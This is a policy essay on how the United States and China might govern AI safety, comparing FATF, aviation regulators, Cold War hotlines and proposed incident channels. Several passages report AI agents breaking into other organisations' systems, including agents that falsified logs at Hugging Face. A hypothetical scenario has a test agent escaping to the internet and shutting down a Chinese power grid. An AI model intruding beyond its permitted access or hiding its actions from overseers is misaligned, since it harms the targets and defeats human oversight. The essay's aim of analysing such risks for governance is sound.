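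FATF published its new evaluation of the United States on 1 December 2026. It rated the effectiveness of American ownership transparency low, as it had ten years earlier, and cut the technical grade to partially compliant. It also rated the supervision of lawyers, accountants and estate agents low. The United States was not put on the grey list, but it has three years to fix the main problems and must report back under the more intensive of FATF's two follow-up procedures. The Treasury had announced the result in November, under a headline about FATF recognising the effectiveness of the American system.

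One could defend this outcome on the merits. FATF rated the United States high or substantial on nine of the 11 goals and praised its law enforcement and banking supervision. The evaluators also graded the United States candidly. Membership does not protect a country from the grey list, since South Africa, a member, left it only in October 2025 (FATF (2025)). Still, *The US might deserve poor marks in FATF's fifth MER*, in the trade journal Money Laundering Bulletin, raised the reasonable question of whether the United States would ever be grey-listed. Banks avoid listed countries largely because they fear American fines and need dollars. No bank could punish the United States in the same way, because leaving the American financial system would hurt the bank far more than the United States.

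The United States depends more on other countries in AI, where its companies need Taiwanese chip factories, Dutch chipmaking machines and South Korean memory. If those countries acted together, they could slow American AI development considerably. But Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, and the Netherlands has restricted its own exports to China under American pressure. None of them seems likely to cut off American companies because Congress had failed to pass a testing law.

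China presents the opposite difficulty, because existing export controls have mostly used up the threat to withhold chips and lithography machines. A promise to resume sales would be a much better incentive, but Washington restricts those sales to limit China's military and economic power, and a certificate for good AI regulation would not change that aim. Trager and colleagues recognised in 2023 that certification would probably be necessary but not sufficient for such exports, so Beijing could meet every standard and still not get the chips.

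Foreign customers may be a better source of pressure. Trager thinks the body would be worth founding even if neither power joined at first, because American and Chinese companies would follow its rules to keep selling in Europe, India, Japan and the Gulf. In an article summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr similarly want countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to admit AI products only after independent audits and pre-release tests. But the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* argues that middle powers can draft standards and give them legitimacy but cannot enforce a pause.

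Both could be right, because they concern different demands. A company would probably accept a few weeks of testing to keep its Indian and Japanese customers. It would be much less likely to stop developing a stronger model for their sake, particularly if its main competitor carried on.

Import rules also don't cover models that nobody sells. Some of the models that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 were internal, and a company could pursue recursive self-improvement for months before offering the result to a customer. Only the government of the country where the work happens could intervene in time. Trager accepts that the body could not match nuclear verification or stop secret government programmes without tracking chips and inspecting sites. He presents the body as groundwork for those stricter measures.

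### What aviation standards do

Aviation is a more encouraging precedent. In late 1944, delegates from more than 50 countries met in Chicago to write rules for international flying after the war. The Americans, who built most of the aircraft, wanted open skies. The British feared that American airlines would take over, and wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* describes how the delegates left this dispute mostly unsettled and agreed on technical matters such as weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences. Countries have negotiated landing rights separately ever since.

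The Chicago Convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which came into existence in 1947 and became a UN agency. National regulators apply its standards, which now fill 19 technical annexes, and accident rates have fallen to historic lows. Regroup Playbook proposes an "ICAO for AI" that would set shared safety rules and leave disputes over export controls and chips to other forums. Trager also cites ICAO, but his plan would penalize countries with inadequate safety regulation by restricting their trade in chips. This would give the standards more force but bring into the safety body the subject on which the United States and China are least likely to agree.

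ICAO audits governments, much as FATF does. Its auditors examine whether a country has proper aviation laws, trains its officials and supervises its airlines, and ICAO publishes how far each country complies. It cannot ground airlines, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses for itself whether other countries meet ICAO's standards and can restrict the airlines of those that fail. Trager and colleagues note that China and the European Union have related policies.

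In 2015, after ICAO's auditors found serious weaknesses in Thailand's supervision of airlines, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. The FAA lowered the country's rating that December, which prevented new Thai services to the United States. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, but the FAA did not restore the rating until 2025. These restrictions were hard for Thailand to ignore because it depended on tourists.

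### How China and the United States certify each other's aircraft

Aircraft designs go through a separate process called type certification. The manufacturer shows its own regulator, through calculations, ground tests and test flights, that a design meets the safety rules. Regulators in other countries can then validate the certificate, usually by reviewing what is new or unusual instead of repeating every test. They trust one another enough to avoid much duplicate work, but each still decides what may fly in its own airspace.

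China and the United States signed an aviation safety agreement in 2005, and in 2017 they agreed detailed procedures for accepting each other's approvals. In practice, acceptance has been lopsided. Chinese airlines have flown Boeing aircraft for decades. The FAA has certified versions of a small Chinese turboprop, the Y-12, but as of 2025 it had not certified China's main passenger jet, the C919, which China approved in 2022. An agreement to recognise certificates does not oblige either side to accept every certificate. A similar agreement for AI could exist for years before an American regulator accepted a Chinese safety assessment of a frontier model, or a Chinese regulator accepted an American one.

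#### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, flight-control software relied on a faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The FAA had certified the 737 MAX, and China had accepted the design. The day after the second crash, China's regulator ordered Chinese airlines to ground their 96 MAX aircraft. The FAA told other regulators the same day that the aircraft was still airworthy, but dozens of countries followed China. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, citing evidence from the crash site and new satellite data.

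China was right, and it could act quickly because it had kept the power to overrule an American certificate. Any agreement on AI should probably keep the same power. If the American government had certified a model and Chinese officials saw it misbehave, they would need to be able to block it without waiting for a standards body to reach consensus.

The grounding was easier to justify than its length. The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software and regulators revised pilot training. The Chinese regulator approved it in December 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. Caution and the pandemic may explain some of the delay, but relations with Washington were also poor, and aircraft orders are a regular part of trade negotiations, as at the Beijing summit in May 2026. Outsiders could not tell how much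 of the delay was about safety, and they would have the same doubt about any Chinese or American decision to reject the other country's AI models.

#### China Eastern flight 5735

On 21 March 2022 a China Eastern Boeing 737-800, an older design than the MAX, dived from cruising height into a hillside in southern China, killing all 132 people on board. Under an ICAO annex, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the country that designed and built it may take part. China therefore led, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) sent a team and helped recover data from the damaged flight recorders at its laboratory in Washington.

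The two countries' investigators were thus able to work together on sensitive evidence at a time of considerable mistrust, but publishing the results proved harder. Within a month, China issued a summary of its preliminary report that gave no cause and reported nothing wrong with the crew's qualifications, the maintenance or the weather. In May 2022 The Wall Street Journal reported that American officials believed, from the flight data, that someone in the cockpit had deliberately put the aircraft into the dive.

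ICAO's rules call for a final report within a year if possible, and otherwise a public statement on each anniversary. In its March 2023 statement, the Chinese regulator called the accident very complicated and extremely rare. A year later it reported no fault in the aircraft before take-off and no problem with the crew's licences or health. Neither statement explained the dive. In 2025, according to press reports, the regulator refused a request for more information, saying that publication could endanger national security and social stability. More than three years after the crash, it had still not published a final report.

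ICAO had no means of making it publish one. The annex also bars countries assisting an investigation from releasing its findings without the lead country's consent. American experts could therefore learn what had happened, but airlines elsewhere had no official way to find out. This would be a serious limitation for AI. If a Chinese or American model escaped its developer's control, a joint inquiry might inform the two governments but not the other developers who were about to make the same mistake.

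### Writing standards without decades of crashes

Aviation's rules draw heavily on lessons from its accidents. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes much of America's leadership in aviation to the NTSB's open investigations and to a system that legally protects people who report near misses. Regroup Playbook adds that investigators separate the search for causes from legal liability so that pilots and manufacturers can admit honest mistakes. Regulators still punish gross negligence. Engineers have used this experience to learn which failures matter and how much safety margin to leave.

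AI has nothing comparable. A frontier model may be obsolete within months, and its successor may fail in new ways. The worst accident people fear, a loss of control over a superhuman system, might leave nobody to investigate it. A standards body could easily write rules based on what is convenient to measure.

However, AI now has something like near misses in the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. Trager adds that Google, Meta and the Chinese company Tencent have discovered similar behaviour in their own agents. Both countries therefore have incidents to learn from, if their companies will share them. A body of this kind can also move fast, as FATF did when it adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

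A standards body for AI could begin with rules for reporting incidents, protecting the people who report them and giving evidence to outside investigators. It could write these rules without knowing in advance how a model will fail. Rules about how safe a model must be before release are harder to write. Early versions would rest mostly on expert judgment, and the body should expect to revise them often.

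## The case for an incident channel and parallel national rules

The United States and China could agree on how to report AI incidents without creating an organisation to receive the reports. Some specialists think that a reporting channel, along with better safety rules inside each country, is about as much as the two governments can manage for now.

### Safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls this approach "AI safety in parallel". Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, expects each government to regulate its own companies because dangerous models threaten its own security, whatever its rival does. The most important decisions would therefore happen within each country. Talks between the two would spread good methods and show each side what the other understands, and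 any binding agreement would be a bonus.

The most useful methods to share are tests of whether a model can design new pathogens or escape its operators' control. American researchers have worked on these problems for longer than Chinese researchers. China has more experience with regulation, including compulsory registration and testing of models, and Sheehan thinks Americans could learn from this without copying its censorship. But a test for a dangerous ability can also help someone build that ability. Sheehan would share a technique that made models 25% safer and 2% more capable. That is sensible, but nobody can measure the two effects that precisely in advance. Where the balance is unclear, Sheehan would discuss only general approaches.

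Talks would also help because a government that knows nothing about its rival's safety work will assume there isn't any, and will feel pressure to race. Sheehan does not ask either side to trust the other's promises, because detailed questions can usually show whether officials have worked on a risk or have only been told to call it serious. An American expert could learn a good deal from an afternoon of such questions, though not whether China would act on what it knew. Talks could also give Washington more reason to worry, if they showed that Chinese officials understood a danger and had done nothing about it.

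Sheehan would walk away if Beijing offered safety measures in exchange for chips, because he thinks a government that regulates only as a concession will do it badly. His worry has some basis in the 2024 Geneva talks, where Chinese officials dismissed American fears of runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally regards any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

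The weakness of parallel national rules is that they rely on each government's self-interest. A government that considers only its own interests will do too little about harm that falls mostly on other countries, and it may accept considerable danger at home if it thinks it is losing the AI race. Parallel rules would not slow such a government down. Sheehan concedes that the approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops, and that the two countries would then have to adapt quickly.

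### A Chinese version

Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reaches similar conclusions in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Xiao expects the rivalry to continue and looks for narrow areas where cooperation would be worthwhile. The most promising is preventing misuse by criminals and terrorists. The two governments could name types of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. For malfunctions, Xiao suggests a technical working group that meets regularly to compare testing and release practices. Protecting children and helping workers adapt are less sensitive issues, so they may be the easiest places to show goodwill.

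Xiao also asks for political restraint, such as no new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a round of talks. The US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres, The Straits Times reported. Trump and Xi still met three days later and, by the American account, discussed AI. Such talks can evidently happen without restraint, though it may improve them.

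Xiao acknowledges that Beijing has not publicly set out its own agenda, which leaves Washington to shape the discussion. Both countries also have what Xiao calls an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities know the most about frontier models while governments have the authority to handle a national crisis. Xiao would therefore begin with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and build a more formal crisis system later.

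### From a company's logs to a foreign government

Bessent presented the American proposal to He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026. He was quoted as wanting to move "from opaque to more transparency" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The proposal left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bessent said the two sides had discussed uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, but the White House text that followed the summit names no responsible agency or procedure (Arab48, 2026, *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"*).

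The channel was still not operating on 17 November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting two days later nor Bessent's remarks afterwards reported that the channel had opened.

The fullest public design for an incident channel comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh recommend a voluntary line between civilian agencies for sharing technical facts, with no commitments on either side. They call their recommendations provisional.

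A warning would normally start with a company noticing something wrong and telling its own government. The company might not notice, however, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified logs. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Karson and Koh agree that these reporting systems are underdeveloped but would start on the channel anyway, because the risks may grow faster than the rules.

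In October 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed combining a secure line to Beijing with domestic rules on independent safety audits before release, reporting of serious failures, and protection for employees who raise concerns, according to IANS. Congress has not enacted the plan. China has a partial equivalent in its cybersecurity rules, which since November 2025 have given operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious incident and most other network operators four hours. These rules are better suited to reporting by the victim of an intrusion than by the developer whose AI agent caused it.

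Each government would next have to decide whether an incident was serious enough to report to the other. Karson and Koh would report an event in which an AI system endangers life or property and an urgent, large-scale response is necessary. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. Triolo describes a much less serious event as a likely trigger, in which an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to a website in either country.

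The choice of threshold makes a large difference. If the Hugging Face break-in had spread from one country to the other, it would have met Triolo's test and probably failed the other two. A low threshold would produce more warnings, but each would reveal an American or Chinese company's failure to a rival. With a high threshold, the channel might go unused for years and then have to work perfectly. To address this, Karson and Koh propose that the two governments exchange routine messages between emergencies. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, similarly want the governments to get into the habit of talking before a crisis.

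The State Department, with technical help from the Commerce Department's testing centre, would send the message to China's Foreign Ministry, which would work with the Cyberspace Administration, China's main AI regulator. Karson and Koh also consider letting the Cyberspace Administration lead, because the diplomats lack technical knowledge. They want both governments to use a common template and to leave accusations and intelligence out of it. One reason for building a new channel is that the existing line between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call, and an agent could do enormous damage in that time.

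### What earlier lines achieved

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct line the following June. It carried typed messages to give each side time to translate and think.

The Washington–Moscow hotline had its first serious use during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. After Israeli forces mistakenly attacked the American ship USS Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the ship's aid. Soviet commanders could otherwise have taken the aircraft for the start of an American intervention. An AI channel would serve a very similar purpose, letting one government explain an alarming event before the other misreads it.

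Staff at the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987, are on duty around the clock to exchange routine notices about missile launches and other military activity. The two sides sent more than 25,000 notices under the New START arms treaty alone. After Russia suspended its part in the treaty in 2023, it stopped sending the treaty's notices but said it would still announce missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Routine exchanges like these can continue, at least in part, when relations are bad.

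The centres have also handled cyber warnings since 2013, but a channel designed for accidents has little effect on a government that is acting deliberately. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the centres to warn Russia against interfering in the American election, after Russian hackers had stolen and leaked Democratic emails.

The US–China record is worse. Karson and Koh write that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in 2001. China left the defence line unused when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, and during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023.

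Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University attributes China's reluctance to talk as much to its hierarchy as to political anger. No Chinese official wants to speak to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days, The Straits Times reported. A new hotline staffed by AI experts would not change that.

The design can allow for it, though. A phone call fails if nobody answers, but a written notice only has to be read. Under standing orders, the Chinese duty officer could acknowledge an American warning about a rogue agent without consulting the leadership. Asking whether China was responsible would still mean waiting for the leadership to answer. Day to day, an AI channel should therefore work more like the risk reduction centres than the hotline, and the popular image of a red phone is probably unhelpful.

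### An agent in the power grid

Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased agent on hacking exercises. Because of a mistake in the set-up, the agent reaches the open internet, breaks into the control system of a power grid in southern China and shuts part of it down. Two cities lose electricity. Chinese engineers trace the intrusion to servers in the United States.

Without an incident channel, Beijing would see what looks very much like preparation for war. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not deliberately attacking.

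If the channel worked, the company would alert the American government, which would notify China within an hour or two that the agent belongs to a private company, that no official authorised the intrusion, and that the company has cut off the servers. The notice would also list the accounts the agent used and the files it changed. Chinese engineers could compare these details with their own records and restore the grid sooner, and their leaders would have a reason to wait before retaliating.

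The notice could not prove that the blackout was an accident, because a government that had ordered the attack might send the same one. The technical details would show only that the Americans knew how the intrusion worked, which would be true in either case. Ending the intrusion immediately would be better evidence, since an attacker would usually want it to continue. Even then, some Chinese officials would suspect that the Americans had been testing their defences.

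The company's logs would now contain a working route into a Chinese power grid, and the American government would probably have a copy. Beijing would want both copies destroyed, but the channel offers no way to check that they had been. The channel also could not make the company pay for the damage or change how it tests agents, which only American law could do.

The channel would be less useful if the agent ran on a Chinese open-weight model that someone in another country had altered. China could truthfully reply that it did not know who was responsible, and it would have no servers to switch off.

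### Human control of attacks on nuclear command

An attack on the systems that detect missile launches and carry orders to nuclear forces would be far more dangerous than a blackout. A government that suddenly lost contact with its missiles could not tell a malfunction from the start of a nuclear strike, and might have only minutes to decide how to respond. In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang each propose rules for this case.

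Sisson would let only humans initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would bar AI from deciding on the use of nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems on its own, and would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. Jiang also wants a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, the other might interpret the response as an attack, and the exchange could escalate before a person had looked at it.

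The rules would ban attacks on nuclear command systems only when no human had ordered them. Both governments should share this modest aim, since neither gains from a war started by its own software.

The hard part is agreeing on what human control means. Jiang warns that the two countries could use the same words to justify different amounts of automation and, in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, calls for more research on how armed forces actually use AI. The Soviet system known as Perimeter, or Dead Hand, shows the problem. It was designed to allow a nuclear launch even if an attack had killed the leadership. A small crew in a bunker still had a part in the decision, but the machinery had already determined most of it.

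The rule Bessent reported from Shenzhen, which requires human involvement in every major military operation, has the same gap. An officer who approved a month-long cyber campaign and let an AI agent choose the targets would arguably satisfy it. Sisson's wording is stricter because it would require a person to initiate the attack on the nuclear system itself. Neither government could tell from outside whether the other was complying with either version.

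The proposals also differ from Karson and Koh's on who should run the line. Karson and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political disputes are especially likely to disrupt military contacts. But a civilian regulator would be of little help with an intrusion into a missile command network. Sisson says in the VOA report that such an incident should reach the two presidents quickly. A civilian channel would then need a fast route to both presidents, and Freeman's account suggests that this route would be slower in Beijing.

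### A first step or a substitute

Several supporters of a channel hope it will grow. Karson and Koh would leave room for a wider scope and more members. Bill's Sinocism proposal places incident notices inside a permanent dialogue that would meet four times a year and eventually open its most successful rules to other countries. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty also treats secure lines as an early stage. Supporters reason that a channel makes the two governments agree on terms and get to know each other's technical staff, which any watchdog would also require.

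Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear, VOA reported. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other. The channel has no enforcement or verification, and it leaves both countries free to develop AI as fast as they like. Supporters of an inspectorate can reasonably fear that a president who dislikes limits will offer a hotline instead.

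Cold War history gives the optimists only weak support. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months after the hotline agreement of 1963, but fear left over from the Cuban missile crisis probably explains both agreements. Arms treaties required much of the traffic through the risk reduction centres, but the centres did not produce those treaties.

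An incident channel meant to become a watchdog might also be less useful for reporting accidents. If Chinese or American officials expected their notices to be used later to find that their country had broken the rules, they would send fewer. The two governments would probably need to keep the channel separate from any body that judged compliance, as aviation keeps accident investigations separate from decisions about blame.

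Domestic law will be the best sign of where these efforts are heading. If Washington and Beijing both require AI companies to report serious incidents, a standards body would have something to examine and certify, even if the incident channel never changed. If the channel opens without those requirements, each government will be able to pass on only what its companies choose to tell it.

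## The case against any joint overseer

The Trump administration wants an incident channel with China but no international body with authority over American companies. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that a prosperous future "will not be secured by a global regulator", as MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reported. He put his faith in sovereign nations, responsible companies and "free people who refuse to be ruled by fear". He said countries could talk about AI, but their talks "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026).

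Trump had told the General Assembly much the same the day before. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that Kratsios had also said it at the Security Council a year earlier, so the policy is older than Claude Mythos and the break-ins of July 2026.

These speeches reject a global regulator, which a body run by two governments would not be. In November Trump himself spoke of guardrails for "the two of us". But most of the reasons American officials give also apply to a two-country body. Some apply more strongly, because China would hold half the power instead of one vote among many.

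The dialogue Bessent outlined in New York on 10 November covers testing methods and incident warnings but includes no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). "Our interests will not always coincide," Bessent said.

### The American lead as protection

Bessent told The Wall Street Journal in April, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over", according to The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026). In September he said that American military defences would not matter if China pulled ahead in AI, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*.

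Anyone who believes the most capable AI could decide a war has a good reason to distrust a joint body. The worst outcome for Americans would then be for China to get that AI first. Unlike an agreement, a lead protects the United States without relying on Beijing to comply. A country that is well ahead can also take more care, because its rival is not about to overtake it.

Trump does not propose using the US lead in AI to develop the technology more cautiously. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he told the UN General Assembly, as transcribed by the conservative site RedState in *Trump: Globalists Will Never Control 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The Justice Department would watch for abuses.

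The American lead may also be too short to rely on. Trump said the United States was ahead "by a lot", but Sacks, his former AI adviser, warned in May that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*. The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* described Chinese open-weight models as nearly as powerful as American ones and much cheaper. It also reported that three American security agencies had accused Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the units of text that models process, from American models since at least late 2024. If the agencies are right, American companies help their competitors catch up whenever they put a better model on sale.

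Sacks said, "The real issue is not what the American labs do," and dismissed the idea of an agency that would approve AI models as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. Two months later OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. A national lead does not protect against an accident at the leading company, where a new kind of accident is most likely to happen first.

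A large lead could also make war more likely. As Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* argues, a country losing a race to superintelligence has a strong incentive to cripple its rival's programme before the rival finishes, by force if necessary. Opponents can reply that a country should not give up an advantage because its rival might attack, and this is right for most military technology. The reply is less convincing if they also believe that the winner would gain permanent control, because the loser would then have little reason to wait.

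Some people who want to beat China still see a place for joint checks. Beall (2025), in written testimony to the House of Representatives, said that the United States would out-compete China commercially and militarily, but that the race to superintelligence "cannot be won – only survived". He was open to a narrow deal on superintelligence if each side could verify it. The argument against joint oversight based on the US lead therefore depends on whether any kind of AI would endanger everyone, including the country that built it, since being first to build such an AI would not protect that country.

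Bessent's remark that "we can't pause" because the Chinese won't is a good reason not to pause alone, but it would no longer apply if both sides agreed to a pause they could check. The Center for American Progress sees this as the optimistic reading of the remark, and the pessimistic reading as being that Washington would carry on regardless. According to The Economist, Chinese diplomats have floated the idea of pausing development, although China has resisted detailed discussion with the Americans.

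### A Chinese vote on American companies

Kratsios told the Security Council, "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf," and advised other governments to do the same for their own people. Americans can vote out a Congress that regulates AI badly, but they could do nothing about a Chinese official on a joint council who delayed an American company's work for reasons that had little to do with safety.

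Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, called the administration "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). The White House complained in its 2025 AI Action Plan that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

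This objection is strong against the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, under which a Chinese inspector could stop an American training run by refusing to sign a form. It is much weaker against Trager's standards body, where China could block a new international standard but American law would still govern what American companies may release. It does not apply to an incident channel, which gives neither country a vote.

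American officials also tend to leave out that a joint inspectorate would give American inspectors the same power over Alibaba or DeepSeek that Chinese inspectors would have over American companies. If the real danger comes from Chinese models, as Sacks believes, that power would be very useful, and Washington has no other way to get it.

Kratsios wants governments to share "best practices to build domestic capacity" and then regulate for themselves. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. His approach is close to the parallel national rules that Sheehan recommends, and it would work reasonably well among governments that want to regulate. Nonzero points out that Kratsios has not explained how sovereignty would protect Americans from a pandemic that someone started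 abroad with AI's help.

### Slow rules and captured regulators

In India in February 2026, Kratsios said that AI could not lead to a better future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", as The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance* reported. Two rivals would have particular trouble keeping rules up to date. After a year of bargaining over a test or a limit, neither would want to reopen it, because the other would ask for something in return. Algorithms improve so quickly that a limit on computation like the one in the draft treaty could be badly out of date before the two governments agreed on a replacement.

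The Trump administration has meanwhile acted quickly on its own. After Anthropic announced Mythos, officials created what the Center for American Progress calls a secret, de facto licensing system for frontier models. They applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which took them off the market for weeks, and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. A joint body would probably have needed months to agree on any of these steps. The drawback of acting this quickly is that the government has not published the rules, and it faces lawsuits seeking their release. While the rules stay secret, companies cannot easily challenge them and foreign governments have no reason to trust them.

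The administration also worries about who would write joint rules. Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee, "We can't let these large labs have regulatory capture, because that will stop innovation", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. Regulatory capture means that regulated companies come to control their regulator. For example, if OpenAI helped draft a rule requiring six months of outside testing for every new model, it could afford to comply, while a start-up or a university might give up.

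There is some support for the suspicion. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, observes that the testing, verification and coordinated pace that Altman and Amodei want would be easiest for a few well-funded companies to meet. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell closed models, and both released new models within about a week of calling for a slower pace, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). The releases are consistent with bad faith, but also with an honest belief that slowing down alone would achieve nothing.

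Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, gave the Security Council a reason to protect smaller and more open developers. When his staff tried to use closed American models against the OpenAI agents that had broken in, the models' safeguards blocked the work, so the staff turned to an open Chinese model. Rules that drove open models off the market could therefore make it harder to defend against attacks.

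The risk of capture is an objection to any AI regulator, however, and it applies at least as well to a purely American one. American companies would probably find a half-Chinese council harder to capture, since Chinese officials would have no interest in protecting OpenAI from competition. The greater risk with a joint body is that the two governments would each look after their own largest companies at the expense of everyone else's.

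### Geneva and the price in chips

Another objection is that Beijing would demand access to advanced chips in exchange for cooperating on safety. The main evidence is the May 2024 meeting in Geneva between American technical experts and Chinese political officials. People familiar with the talks told The Economist that the Chinese refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its export controls on advanced chips.

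If this account is accurate, the Americans offered expertise while the Chinese made a demand. But the published accounts come largely from the American side, and they differ slightly on whether the Chinese refused to discuss safety or only dismissed the American fears. The choice of delegates doesn't prove bad faith either, because Chinese foreign-ministry officials usually lead talks with foreign governments, and technical specialists might have had no authority to say anything. Beijing probably sees chip controls as the most important American policy on AI, so its delegation was likely to raise them.

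China has also broken off talks with the United States over disputes about other subjects. It suspended climate talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and resumed them only after Biden and Xi met that November. In July 2024 it suspended arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. Missing a few climate meetings did limited damage, but if China sent inspectors home from its data centres after an arms sale, the United States could not tell whether China was protesting or hiding something, and would have to prepare for the worse possibility.

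This seems to be the best evidence against an inspectorate that relies on continuous access. It is weaker evidence against a standards body. An incident channel could resume after a suspension, but it would be unavailable when relations were worst. Beijing has a similar complaint, because Trump has ordered the United States out of several global bodies and cut funding for others. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably wonder whether the United States would keep to an agreement after the president who authorised it left office.

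China's more recent conduct is a little more encouraging. Six months after Geneva, Xi joined Biden in affirming human control over nuclear weapons without getting any relief from chip controls. In September 2026, looser chip controls were among Xi's top requests, according to Roytburg, yet China agreed to a dialogue and an incident mechanism, and the published American text included no promises on chips. Beijing seems willing to accept small safety measures for their own sake, but nobody has tested whether it would accept a large one.

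Sheehan would refuse any exchange of chips for safety, and Bessent called it "very important" to keep advanced chips out of other countries' hands. A practical reason to refuse is that China could quickly abandon a safety promise, and the United States could not easily recover the chips it had sold.

The case for trading chip sales for inspections starts from the fact that limiting AI training means limiting how chips are used. China would be very unlikely to let foreigners count its chips while the United States stopped it from buying more. Washington could also sell the chips in instalments, each dependent on inspection, so that China would lose its next delivery if it cheated. This would not work for every chip, but frontier developers need a steady supply because the hardware becomes obsolete within a few years.

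The disagreement therefore depends on the measure. The two countries can run an incident channel without discussing chips, but they would probably have to discuss them to negotiate a cap on training. An American who rules out any chip sale should expect little beyond the channel.

### Whether Beijing means it

Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, told The Economist that China's stated concerns about AI safety are performative and meant "to make the Americans look bad". Many American AI researchers also doubt that Chinese officials are sincere. They can point to DeepSeek, which released its v4 model in April 2026 with documents that left out safeguards common at American companies. The Economist offers more innocent explanations: Chinese models may not yet be powerful enough to be existentially dangerous, and the companies may lack the time and money to test them.

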